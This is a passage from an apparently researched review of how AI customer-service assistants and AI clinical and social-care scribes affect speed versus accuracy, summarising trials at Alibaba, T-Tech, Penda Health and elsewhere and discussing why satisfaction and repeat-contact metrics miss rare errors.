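Even a measure that includes the people harmed by errors may barely move, because they are so few. Suppose the assistant in the running example saves one minute on each of its 50,000 monthly conversations, or 833 hours in total. It also makes ten serious errors. If 10% of customers answer a five-point survey, the company gets 5,000 ratings, and on average one of them comes from a wronged customer. If that customer gives a 1 instead of a typical 4.5, the effect on the monthly average is

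(4.5 − 1) ÷ 5,000 = 0.0007 points.

When errors double from ten to twenty, a second customer affected by an error replies, and the average falls by another 0.0007. A dashboard that rounds to two decimal places will usually show no change.

Reporting the average rating to more decimal places wouldn't help much. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of about one point, chance alone will typically move an average of 5,000 ratings by about 0.014, twenty times the effect of the extra errors. Even if all twenty wronged customers answered the survey and gave a 1, the average would fall by only about 0.014.

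The calculation also assumes that wronged customers know about the error when they give their ratings. The customer in the table did not know, and a rating of five from them would raise the average slightly.

Reading the low ratings one by one would work better than averaging them, but it takes time. If the company's ratings followed the pattern on Potteiger's fundraising platform, about 450 of the 5,000 would be three or lower, and at most one or two of those would come from customers with a serious error. In some months there would be none, because with ten errors and a 10% response rate, the chance that no affected customer replies is about 35%. At the 5.55% response rate on Potteiger's platform, it is about 56%.

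The time saved may be worth more than the losses. At £15 an hour, 833 hours of staff time are worth about £12,500 a month, while twenty refused refunds of £300 each come to £6,000. But the company gets the savings, while the customers bear the losses. The refused refunds may even improve the company's accounts, since it has kept money it would have paid out if those customers had known the real deadline.

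### How many failures go unnoticed

There is no good estimate of how often organisations miss their assistants' errors. Bajaj, an independent researcher, attempted one in August 2026 by collecting 36 public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company reports and the press. Bajaj classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning no monitoring alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

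The 53% applies only to this collection of incidents, not to AI failures in general. Bajaj chose the incidents by hand, and cases that reach a court or a regulator tend to be severe. Some did not involve an AI assistant, such as the failures of the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system. The collection also omits failures that nobody has discovered, so the true share of silent failures could be higher.

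Whether an incident counts as silent also depends on judgement. Bajaj assigned all the labels. A second person independently classified 20 incidents by type of failure, but Bajaj reports no such check on whether they were silent. Five of the 19 silent cases were failures of the measuring system, a category that Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that category, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent. Bajaj also writes that no alert fired when a lawyer filed citations invented by ChatGPT, but labels that incident "delayed" instead of silent.

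*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal AI system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. Wu selected only incidents that had gone unnoticed for a time, and they stayed unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one case, a fault put the text of an error message where the system expected news. The language model turned it into an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the system delivered this as a routine digest while every automated test still passed.

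The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, but a person reading the output eventually caught about 70% of the silent failures. This figure comes from a single system whose own operators classified the incidents. The owner also read the output regularly and knew what it was supposed to contain, which is rarely true of a customer asking about a returns policy.

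## Does faster customer service also solve the customer's problem?

To find out whether faster service leaves more problems unsolved, a company has to measure both speed and whether the problem was solved in the same conversations, ideally after randomly assigning who gets the assistant. Two experiments at Alibaba and one at T-Tech, a technology company, did this. All three tracked repeat contact, so they could detect at least some of the customers who got a bad answer and came back later.

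### An early study with patchy quality data

Much of the research on AI in customer service builds on *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which followed 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines. The workers answered technical questions from small American businesses about a large company's software. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies that they could use, edit or ignore. Workers got the assistant at different times, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, and the researchers compared their results with those of colleagues without it.

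With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour, and nearly all of the gain came from speed. The average chat had taken 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled about 15% more chats an hour. The share of chats they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, but this was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The net promoter score (the share of surveyed customers who would recommend the worker, minus the share who would not) barely changed. Among the most skilled workers, the resolution rate and the net promoter score both fell slightly, and those drops were statistically significant.

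Resolutions per hour is a better measure than chats per hour because it excludes unresolved chats. But the subcontractors that employed many of the workers did not record quality consistently, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could calculate resolutions per hour for only some workers. Neither quality measure tests whether the advice was correct, even though half of the conversations were about payroll, taxes or account access.

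### Suggested replies at Alibaba

Ni and colleagues studied a randomised trial at Alibaba, using records of whether customers came back. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave its drafting assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen support workers and withheld it from 3,045 others, all with less than a year in the job. Together they handled 2.56 million chats. After 38% of those chats, the customer returned with the same problem within three days.

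Many workers ignored the suggestions, so the trial produced two sets of estimates. The effect of access is the difference in outcomes between everyone who was offered the assistant, including those who never used it, and everyone who was not. The effect of use is the estimated change when a worker goes from using the suggestions in no chats to using them in every chat.

Comparing users directly with non-users would be misleading, because workers with lower ratings used the assistant more. The researchers instead scaled up the effect of access. On days with rated chats, access raised the share of chats in which workers used a suggestion by 22.8 percentage points, and it raised the average rating by 0.042 points. If the whole improvement came from those extra uses, the effect of use is

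0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.184 points.

This assumes that having the assistant on screen has no effect on workers who ignore it. A check on workers who never used it found no significant effects, which supports the assumption.

| Measure | Effect of access | Estimated effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% (3.2 seconds) | −32.3% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% (5.7 seconds) | −4.2% |
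| Average rating out of five | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were one or two | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning within three days | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

The time estimates are on a logarithmic scale, so reading them as percentages exaggerates large drops. The 32.3% figure corresponds to a reduction of about 28%.

Customers were a little happier and contacted customer service again about as often. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of having access to the assistant on repeat contact extends roughly 0.4 percentage points either side of zero, which rules out a large change but not a small one. Taobao received about 400,000 requests for after-sales chats a day, so an increase of 0.4 points across all of them would mean about 1,600 more returning customers every day.

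Ni and colleagues think repeat contact stayed the same because the assistant didn't change which remedies workers could offer. Alibaba's rules set those remedies, such as a refund or an exchange. The assistant could help a worker find the right remedy sooner and explain it better, but it couldn't help a customer whose case the rules didn't cover.

The average also combines workers who got very different results. Ni and colleagues divided workers into fifths by their pre-trial customer ratings. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the highest. The top fifth was the only group with a significant change in repeat contact. Access raised it by 0.9 points, and using the assistant in every chat would raise it by an estimated 4.1 points.

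The rating estimates for these groups are probably too extreme. Some workers were in the bottom fifth partly because of bad luck in the weeks before the trial, so their ratings would have recovered somewhat without help, just as some ratings in the top fifth would have slipped. Comparing treated and untreated workers within the same fifth would remove this effect. Ni and colleagues describe their analysis as such a comparison, but the published table lists only a time trend shared by all workers, not a separate one for each fifth. The results also look too large. Using the assistant in every chat supposedly adds 2.14 points in the lowest fifth, which would raise those workers from 2.18 to 4.32, well above the 4.01 that the top fifth averaged before the trial.

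The rise in repeat contact is less exposed to this problem, because Alibaba's ratings, not repeat contacts, determined who was in which group. Most of the rise came from customers who returned within ten minutes. With the assistant used in every chat, these returns rose by 3.5 points, while later returns rose by 0.7 points, which was not significant. Top workers who used the assistant also seem to have spent more time in other chats, and they replied more slowly later in a conversation. Their customers may have come back because the chat had stalled, whether or not the advice was right.

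Repeat contact may also have missed errors that the workers passed on. Workers in the lowest fifth used 37.0% of suggestions whose diagnosis did not match the category they recorded at the end of the chat, nearly the same share as when it did match (40.4%), though a mismatch is not always a mistake.

### An AI agent that talks to the customer

By August 2024, Alibaba was testing a system that wrote to customers itself and carried out the steps needed to resolve a problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 647 workers. The data cover 680,676 chats, including two weeks of chats from before the launch. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised the AI agent on standard problems and handled everything else themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without it. The supervising workers could take over at any time, and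 a monitoring program handed them chats when the AI agent couldn't handle the problem or the customer seemed upset.

Only 5.8% of chats were simple enough to be eligible for the AI agent. The table compares supervisors' results with those of the workers who had no AI agent. Repeat contact means that a customer returned with the same problem within seven days, which happened after 43% of all chats.

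| Measure | Chats eligible for the AI agent | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Average rating out of five | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not significant) |
| Repeat contact | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |

Customers with eligible problems gave much lower ratings, but a manager who looked only at the last column would see faster service and no loss of quality. The drop doesn't show in the overall average because those chats were few and ratings for the rest improved. With the AI agent taking some of the work, supervisors switched away from their other customers less often.

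Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the AI agent had little effect on whether problems were resolved is too reassuring for eligible chats. The 95% confidence interval for repeat contact runs from about −0.6 to +5.2 percentage points, so the agent may have made no difference or may have caused one extra return for every twenty chats. The increase became statistically significant when the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day.

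They also looked at the endings of the 11,069 chats that the AI agent started, and matched each one with a similar chat that a worker had handled alone. The chat-length percentages below are converted from the logarithmic estimates.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Length of chat | Average rating | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.86 | −0.6 points (not significant) |
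| Program handed over a problem the AI agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | +21% | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Program handed over an upset customer | 8.6% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (borderline) |

Wang and colleagues argue that the program handed over upset customers too late. Supervisors also put less effort into these chats, sending an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in the other handovers. This explanation is plausible, but the matching can't establish it. Chats are in the "upset customer" row because they had already gone badly, while the chats they were matched with are ordinary ones with similar customers and problems. Some of the upset customers might have been just as upset if a human had helped them from the start.

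An automation rate would count the chats that the AI agent finished alone as successes. These chats took about half as long as comparable human chats, and customers came back no more often afterward, but they rated the AI agent's chats almost a full point lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the way the AI agent communicates. Some customers may also have been unhappy with the result and seen no point in asking again.

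### A new assistant against an old bot at T-Tech

T-Tech had more direct evidence of quality because experts read samples of the conversations. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about the company's referral programme, which pays customers bonuses for inviting friends. The assistant replaced a bot that followed 20 predefined scenarios, and both could pass a customer to a human operator.

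The developers started from operators' past replies, but about a quarter of the factual claims in them lacked full support in the documents and customer records that the assistant could consult. If it had simply imitated the operators, it would have learned to state things it couldn't check. The company filled some of the gaps in its documentation. It then trained the assistant with a score based mainly on

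p × (0.3 + 0.7c),

where p measures how well the evidence the assistant had retrieved supported its claims, and c measures how much of the operator's verified information the answer covered. A fully supported answer that covered half of that information would score 0.65. One that covered all of it, but with only half of its claims supported, would score 0.5.

For eight days, T-Tech randomly assigned customers to the old bot or the new assistant, with more than 17,500 conversations in each group.

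| Measure | Old bot | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Operator time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average rating out of five | 4.45 | 4.38 |

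Efficiency and quality improved together, with errors falling by almost two-thirds. The reviewers did not know which system they were reviewing, and an error counted only if at least three of the five put it in the same category. Ratings dropped slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount, so a company that judged quality by ratings alone would have missed the fall in errors.

Most of that fall came from actions unrelated to what the customer needed, which the old bot took in 17.1% of reviewed interactions and the new assistant took in 1.5%. Unrelated advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, although that could be chance. The new assistant was much better at working out what customers wanted, but these categories are little help in judging whether it got facts such as bonus amounts and deadlines right.

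A separate review of 722 segments of conversation found critical errors in 0.7% of the new assistant's work, well below the company's limit of 5%. Stoianov and colleagues give no matching figure for the old bot. A bot that sends prewritten messages may often give irrelevant answers, but it has fewer chances to make up details such as a deadline. So the trial shows that the new assistant rarely made critical errors, but it doesn't show whether it made them less often than the old bot.

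An earlier nine-day trial shows that efficiency metrics can miss such errors. T-Tech compared the final assistant with a version trained to imitate answers from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The two had similar automation rates (84.4% for the final assistant and 82.2% for the imitating version) and cut operator time by similar amounts (28.6% and 26.9%). But reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of the final assistant's conversations and 3.1% of the imitating version's, and unsupported factual claims in 0.6% and 5.0% of their answers.

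After the launch, the weekly automation rate rose to between 84% and 88%. Reviewers found errors of any severity in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations, compared with 9.3% during the trial. The higher error rate doesn't prove that quality declined, because the mix of questions may have changed and the trial's review sample was small, but it justifies the company's decision to keep reviewing conversations after the trial.

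### Is a repeat contact a sign of error?

Customers often contact support again for reasons other than an error in the first conversation. At T-Tech, 28.9% of the new assistant's conversations led to a repeat contact within 48 hours, but reviewers found errors in only 9.3% of interactions. If the reviewed sample was typical, at least two-thirds of the repeat contacts had another cause, even if every error brought the customer back.

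When faster service doesn't solve a customer's problem, it is often because no reply could. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises an experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations. AI suggestions helped the workers reply 22% faster, but customers with repeat complaints became hardly any happier. Many of these complaints came from operational faults such as recurring delivery problems. Even if a worker accurately explains why a parcel is late, the customer will write again if it doesn't arrive.

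Other customers never return even though the answer was wrong. The invented cases below show how an online shop that counts customers who return within three days would record different outcomes.

| What happens | Was the answer wrong? | Likely to return within three days? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a refund code that doesn't work | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant explains a delay correctly, but the parcel still doesn't come | No | Yes |
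| The assistant correctly refuses a refund, and the customer tries again | No | Yes |
| The assistant gives the wrong return period, as in the running example | Yes | No, the customer finds out on day 46 |
| The assistant wrongly says that no refund is due, and the customer accepts it | Yes | No |

Repeat contact therefore works best for errors that customers discover quickly and can still do something about.

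The measured improvement also depends on the time window. After 48 hours, the share of conversations followed by a repeat contact was 5.2 percentage points lower for T-Tech's new assistant than for the old bot. After five days, it was only 2.9 points lower, because the share had grown by 10.9 points for the new assistant and 8.6 for the old bot. With this many conversations, that difference in growth is unlikely to be due to chance. The new assistant seems to have prevented some repeat contacts and postponed others.

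Stoianov and colleagues give an invented example of an error that could have this effect. The assistant finds a rule that a customer's status will update within 96 hours, but tells the customer that the bonus will arrive in that time. The customer has no reason to complain until the fifth day. The later contacts don't prove that there were hidden errors, though, because a customer who gets a correct answer may also wait as advised and then ask for an update.

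Even a well-chosen window would do little to reveal rare errors. Suppose the company in the running example had Alibaba's three-day rate of 38%. About 19,000 of its 50,000 monthly conversations would lead to the customer coming back, and that number would typically vary by about 110 from month to month by chance alone. If serious errors doubled from ten to twenty and all ten additional customers came back within three days, the rate would rise only from 38.00% to 38.02%.

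### When speed and quality parted

The results depended partly on what the assistant replaced. T-Tech's old bot often misidentified what customers wanted, so a more accurate system could both save operators' time and prevent errors. Alibaba's AI agent took over standard problems that human staff were already handling, and ratings for those chats fell. The same pattern may explain why, in the studies of suggested replies, the least skilled workers gained the most, while the best workers gained little speed and lost some quality.

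The results also depended on whether the assistant could address the reason customers came back. Alibaba's suggestions made workers faster and more pleasant to deal with but did not change the remedies, and the rate of repeat contact stayed the same. T-Tech improved its documentation, rewarded supported answers in training and set a limit on critical errors before launch. Its trial tested these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

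This explanation is tentative because there are so few experiments. It suggests that T-Tech's assistant would have compared less favorably with the company's human operators than with its old bot, but the trial did not compare the assistant with the operators.

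## Do AI-written medical and social-care records save time at the cost of accuracy?

A customer who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can complain, but a patient may never read the note of their own consultation, and the next doctor who opens it may have nothing to compare it with. In the pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the supplier deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days. An error can therefore stay in a record for years before anyone acts on it. Repeat contact and satisfaction scores won't reveal it, so someone has to read the notes to find it.

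### From speech to record

A scribe produces a note in three steps, and errors can enter at each. First, speech-recognition software turns the recording into text, and it sometimes gets words wrong. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that their scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, into "patient reports no fun". Any reader would spot those errors, but it is much harder to spot when the software replaces a drug's name with that of another real drug. The software can also pick up background talk. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* describes an orthopaedic office where 6 of 68 AI notes contained critical inaccuracies, and in five of the six the software had included stray background words or fragments of conversation.

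A language model then condenses the transcript. The review *For the record* points out that a clinical record, unlike a transcript, requires a judgement about what matters and what to leave out. The model can get this wrong even when every word of the transcript is right. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, lists drafts that recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, or reduced conditional instructions for a drug to "take for one month". *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that AI scribes also carried interpreters' errors into the notes in simulated English and Spanish consultations.

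Finally, the software arranges the text under the headings of a template. A heading such as "examination" or "plan" is meant to have text under it, even if the conversation included nothing relevant. This may be why one of the Ontario systems wrote "no masses found". In one draft, the cardiologists found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about having cancer.

People who write their own notes also mishear, forget and leave things out. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* observes that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive-care records. AI scribes should therefore be judged on whether their notes contain more errors, or worse ones, than the records they replace.

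### What the randomised trials measured

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another scribe called Nabla, or neither. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 at one academic health system in California. Its main outcome was the time physicians spent writing notes.

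| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to physicians in the group | 24,696 | 23,653 |
| Share of visits in which they used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Change in writing time, compared with no scribe | −1.7% (not significant) | −9.5% |
| Change in self-reported task load (scale of 0 to 400) | −39.9 | −31.7 (borderline) |
| Frequency of clinically significant inaccuracies, as physicians rated it (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 2.8 |

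The two scribe groups had 48,349 visits in total, but physicians used the scribe in only about 15,000. If Nabla's whole saving came from the visits in which physicians used it, and those visits were otherwise typical, writing time in them fell by about 32% (9.5 ÷ 0.295). Averaged over all visits, the saving was small. According to an opinion column in The American Bazaar (2026), the reduction in one of the first randomised trials was about 23 seconds.

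*One note in three* (2026) points out that Lukac and colleagues got their inaccuracy figures by surveying physicians about how often they noticed errors, not by auditing the notes. The average of 2.7 corresponds to "occasionally", which can't be converted into an error rate because a physician who sees one bad draft a week and another who sees one a day might both choose that word. The question also provides no baseline, since physicians without a scribe had no AI drafts to rate. A hospital choosing between the products would learn that Nabla probably saved more time, but very little about which one was more accurate.

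Physicians using DAX reported a lower task load even though their writing time hardly changed. Clinicians may value an AI scribe because it lets them look at the patient instead of typing. That is a real benefit, but it makes their approval weak evidence that the scribe saves time, and even weaker evidence that its notes are accurate.

A second randomised trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of clinicians start using the tool at different times and in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, note quality did not decline, and diagnostic codes for billing became more accurate. That combination makes this the best result for scribes from a randomised trial so far.

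Larger studies without randomisation have found savings of a similar size. One, which included the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, compared about 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. Scribes cut documentation time by 16 minutes in an eight-hour day, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. The comparison group had no access to a scribe but worked in areas where some colleagues did, and without random assignment the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review that found only two randomised trials of scribes, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty. Its pooled estimate was a reduction of 0.24 standard deviations, but the confidence interval included a possible increase.

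### What physicians found in their own notes

In Taylor's study, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and checked 356 of them (4.7%). For each draft they checked, they recorded whether it contained each of four types of error and rated the severity of any they found from 0 to 5, according to the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. One type, an "accidental inclusion", is something said in the consultation that the scribe recorded wrongly or should have left out.

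| Type of error | Drafts containing it | Drafts in which its severity was 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Taylor concludes that 94.7% of the drafts were free of significant errors, counting only errors rated 4 or 5 as significant. Physicians had concerns about 32% of the drafts. Many of the errors they flagged were trivial, such as a remark about the patient's ability to use a computer, but one draft told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was never the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Fabrications were less common than omissions, but 22% of them were serious, compared with 11% of omissions.

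The remaining 5.3% of drafts contained a potentially serious error. If the 356 were typical, so did about 400 of the 7,545 drafts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 260 to 620. Physicians could correct the drafts before signing, and a later section covers how often they do. The supplier's data show only that the amount of editing varied widely. Physicians changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 notes with data, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another.

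The Hawaii pilot in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* had similar results. Physicians rated 494 notes on a five-point scale. For accuracy, they gave 86.6% of the notes one of the top two scores and 4.7% one of the bottom two. For thoroughness, they gave 82.5% one of the top two scores. Neither study had the same physicians rate notes they had written without a scribe, so neither can show whether accuracy rose or fell.

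### What self-review can miss

Physicians who check their own notes have one advantage over outside reviewers: they know what they saw when they examined the patient, even if nobody said it aloud. But they work from memory. In Taylor's study, the median review took place about four hours after the visit, and the reviewers did not compare the draft with a transcript. Physicians may also remember less of a visit when a machine writes the note. Medical Economics (2026) describes a UK review that mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians not recognising their own notes.

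Taylor's definition of an omission makes the problem larger. The survey asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included without the AI. A symptom the patient mentioned but the physician did not register could not count as missing, because the physician would have left it out too.

Omissions are also harder to see than fabrications because nothing on the screen shows that a sentence is missing. If self-review overlooks omissions, they should make up a smaller share of the errors it finds than in studies where reviewers have the conversation in front of them, and they do. Omissions were 45% of the errors in Taylor's study. *One note in three* summarises earlier tests with scripted or simulated consultations, in which omissions were 54% of one product's errors, 83% of another's and 76% across a group of five. The comparison is rough because the products differed and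 Taylor counted a draft with five omissions only once, which lowers the share.

The volunteers could have biased the results in either direction. The 31 physicians were early adopters who may have liked the tool. Each was supposed to check 20 notes, but the median physician checked 11. Busy physicians might have filled in the form only when something in a draft annoyed them.

### AI notes beside human notes

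Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues recorded five simulated primary-care visits for the US Veterans Health Administration, then had eleven AI scribes and a group of human clinicians write notes from the recordings. Six raters scored each note without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it, according to NEJM Clinician. HealthDay (2026) reports a total of 18 human note-takers and 30 raters. The AI notes scored lower than the human notes on every aspect of quality. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) lists thoroughness, organisation and usefulness as the weakest aspects.

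The test was in some ways harder on the AI scribes than ordinary work. According to NEJM Clinician, speakers had accents in two of the five visits, one visit had background noise, and both people wore masks in one. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes struggled especially with noise and masks, so the average gap in a clinic would depend on how common those conditions are there. The human note-takers could also give the recording their full attention, and a doctor writing notes between patients on a busy morning may do worse. The raters also saw unedited AI drafts, which a clinician would normally edit.

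Earlier comparisons often favoured AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare* summarises one small study in which notes written by ChatGPT averaged 35.9 on the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, against 31.6 for dictated notes and 30.4 for typed ones. Yet 4 of the 11 ChatGPT notes contained invented content. The instrument adds up scores for separate qualities, so a clear, detailed and well-organised note can lose a few points for a false sentence and still outscore a typed or dictated one. A hospital that tracks only the total could therefore record an improvement while invented content enters its files.

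Results also vary with the patient's age. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes over 710 emergency visits. The AI's notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children, and physicians spent longer in the notes section of the record when they used the AI.

More detailed notes may not lead to more care. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) examined 20,302 notes of annual check-ups at two Boston hospital systems. Notes from visits with an AI scribe recorded more psychiatric symptoms than those from similar visits without one. But the odds that the physician made a new psychiatric diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or referred the patient were 17% lower with an AI scribe. Visits with a human scribe showed no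 clear difference in these odds.

One possible explanation is that physicians who approve a finished draft may not think about each symptom as they would have to when writing the note themselves. The study can't establish this. It matched visits on patient characteristics instead of randomising them, and physicians who chose to use the scribe may already have treated fewer patients for psychiatric problems. The study also used a language model to estimate symptoms from the notes, so scribes that write down passing remarks would make patients look more unwell than they were. If the extra symptoms were mild, fewer prescriptions may have been appropriate.

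### The errors that UK social workers described

In social care, much of the evidence comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews. The charity CARE (2026) says 85 local authorities were using the tools. It summarises reports of false details and "gibberish" in people's records, as well as the invented suicidal thoughts mentioned earlier. A social worker who reads that a person has considered suicide may treat them very differently, and the person may not know why.

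The benefits also varied widely. Oliver Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that some social workers had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Several said they could work normal hours for the first time in years, and some used the time saved to talk to children about more than the law required.

Interviews can show that an error happens but not how often. Suppose 30 social workers had each used a tool for 200 records, and one remembered it inventing a mention of suicidal thoughts. That would suggest a rate of one in 6,000 records. If ten more such errors had gone unnoticed, the true rate would be about one in 550, but the interviews would still have revealed only one. Interviewers also choose people with experience of the tools, and people remember a shocking error better than a dull one, such as a wrong date, even if the date later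 matters in court.

There is no good baseline for human-written social-care records either. Stephen Morgan told the webinar that staff in the Dumfries and Galloway pilot felt they were getting on top of their case recording for the first time in a long while. Records that staff haven't had time to write are missing altogether, so a tool that clears the backlog could improve the files even if it makes some mistakes.

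Morgan's safeguards show how hard those mistakes are to find afterwards. First-line managers check that each record is personal to the child or family and does not look AI-written. This is a sensible check on style and may catch a generic or garbled passage, but a manager who was not at the meeting can't tell whether a fluent, personal sentence is true.

### An AI adviser that reduced errors in Kenya

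Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, used a language model to check records rather than write them. Its AI Consult tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, runs in the background while a clinician fills in the record. It shows green if it detects no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for something that could endanger the patient. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

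*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic an AI decision-support tool. A panel of 108 physicians then read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and rated each part of the visit from one to five. A rating of one or two meant a clinically meaningful error.

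The study gives the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avert one, which together imply the approximate error rates in the table. For diagnosis, the tool averted one error in every 18.1 visits, or 5.5 per 100. If that was a 16% reduction, the rate without the tool was 5.5 ÷ 0.16, or about 35%.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction |
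|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These results cover the seven weeks after an initial month in which clinicians got used to the tool. During that first month, clinicians with the tool already made 17% fewer errors in taking the history and 14% fewer in choosing tests. They made only 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, and both differences could be due to chance. Clinicians were ignoring many of the red alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached staff and told clinicians how they compared with colleagues on one measure, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. That share fell from 35–40% to about 20%.

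This success metric is very easy to collect, and Korom and colleagues checked it against the physicians' ratings. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis and in 21% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, the error rates were similar, at 29% for red and 31% for green, so an organisation could not assume that the metric worked equally well for every type of decision.

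OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician panel. The reviewers were blinded, so they could not deliberately favour the group with the tool, which protects the comparison to some extent. But they often disagreed about whether a visit contained a treatment error. Agreement between pairs of reviewers was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement is more likely to obscure a difference between the groups than to create one, but it makes the claim that half of all visits involved a treatment error very uncertain.

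### Better records or better care?

The reviewers in Nairobi saw only the patients' records. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write down missing details, and the largest improvement was in the patient history, so some of the gain may have come from more complete records rather than better care. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant.

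Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, separated the two in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers at two clinics saw each patient and wrote a care plan, then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which came after the feedback. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections.

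Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the changes did not bring treatment closer to what the tests showed was needed. The model's advice led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones, though they overwhelmingly said the feedback was helpful.

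The Kano result weakens the argument that a better-looking record means better care, because a reviewer who has only the record can't see what the clinician failed to notice or write down. It doesn't refute the Nairobi result, because the health workers in Kano had less training than Penda's clinicians, received the feedback only after completing a plan, and had no coaching campaign.

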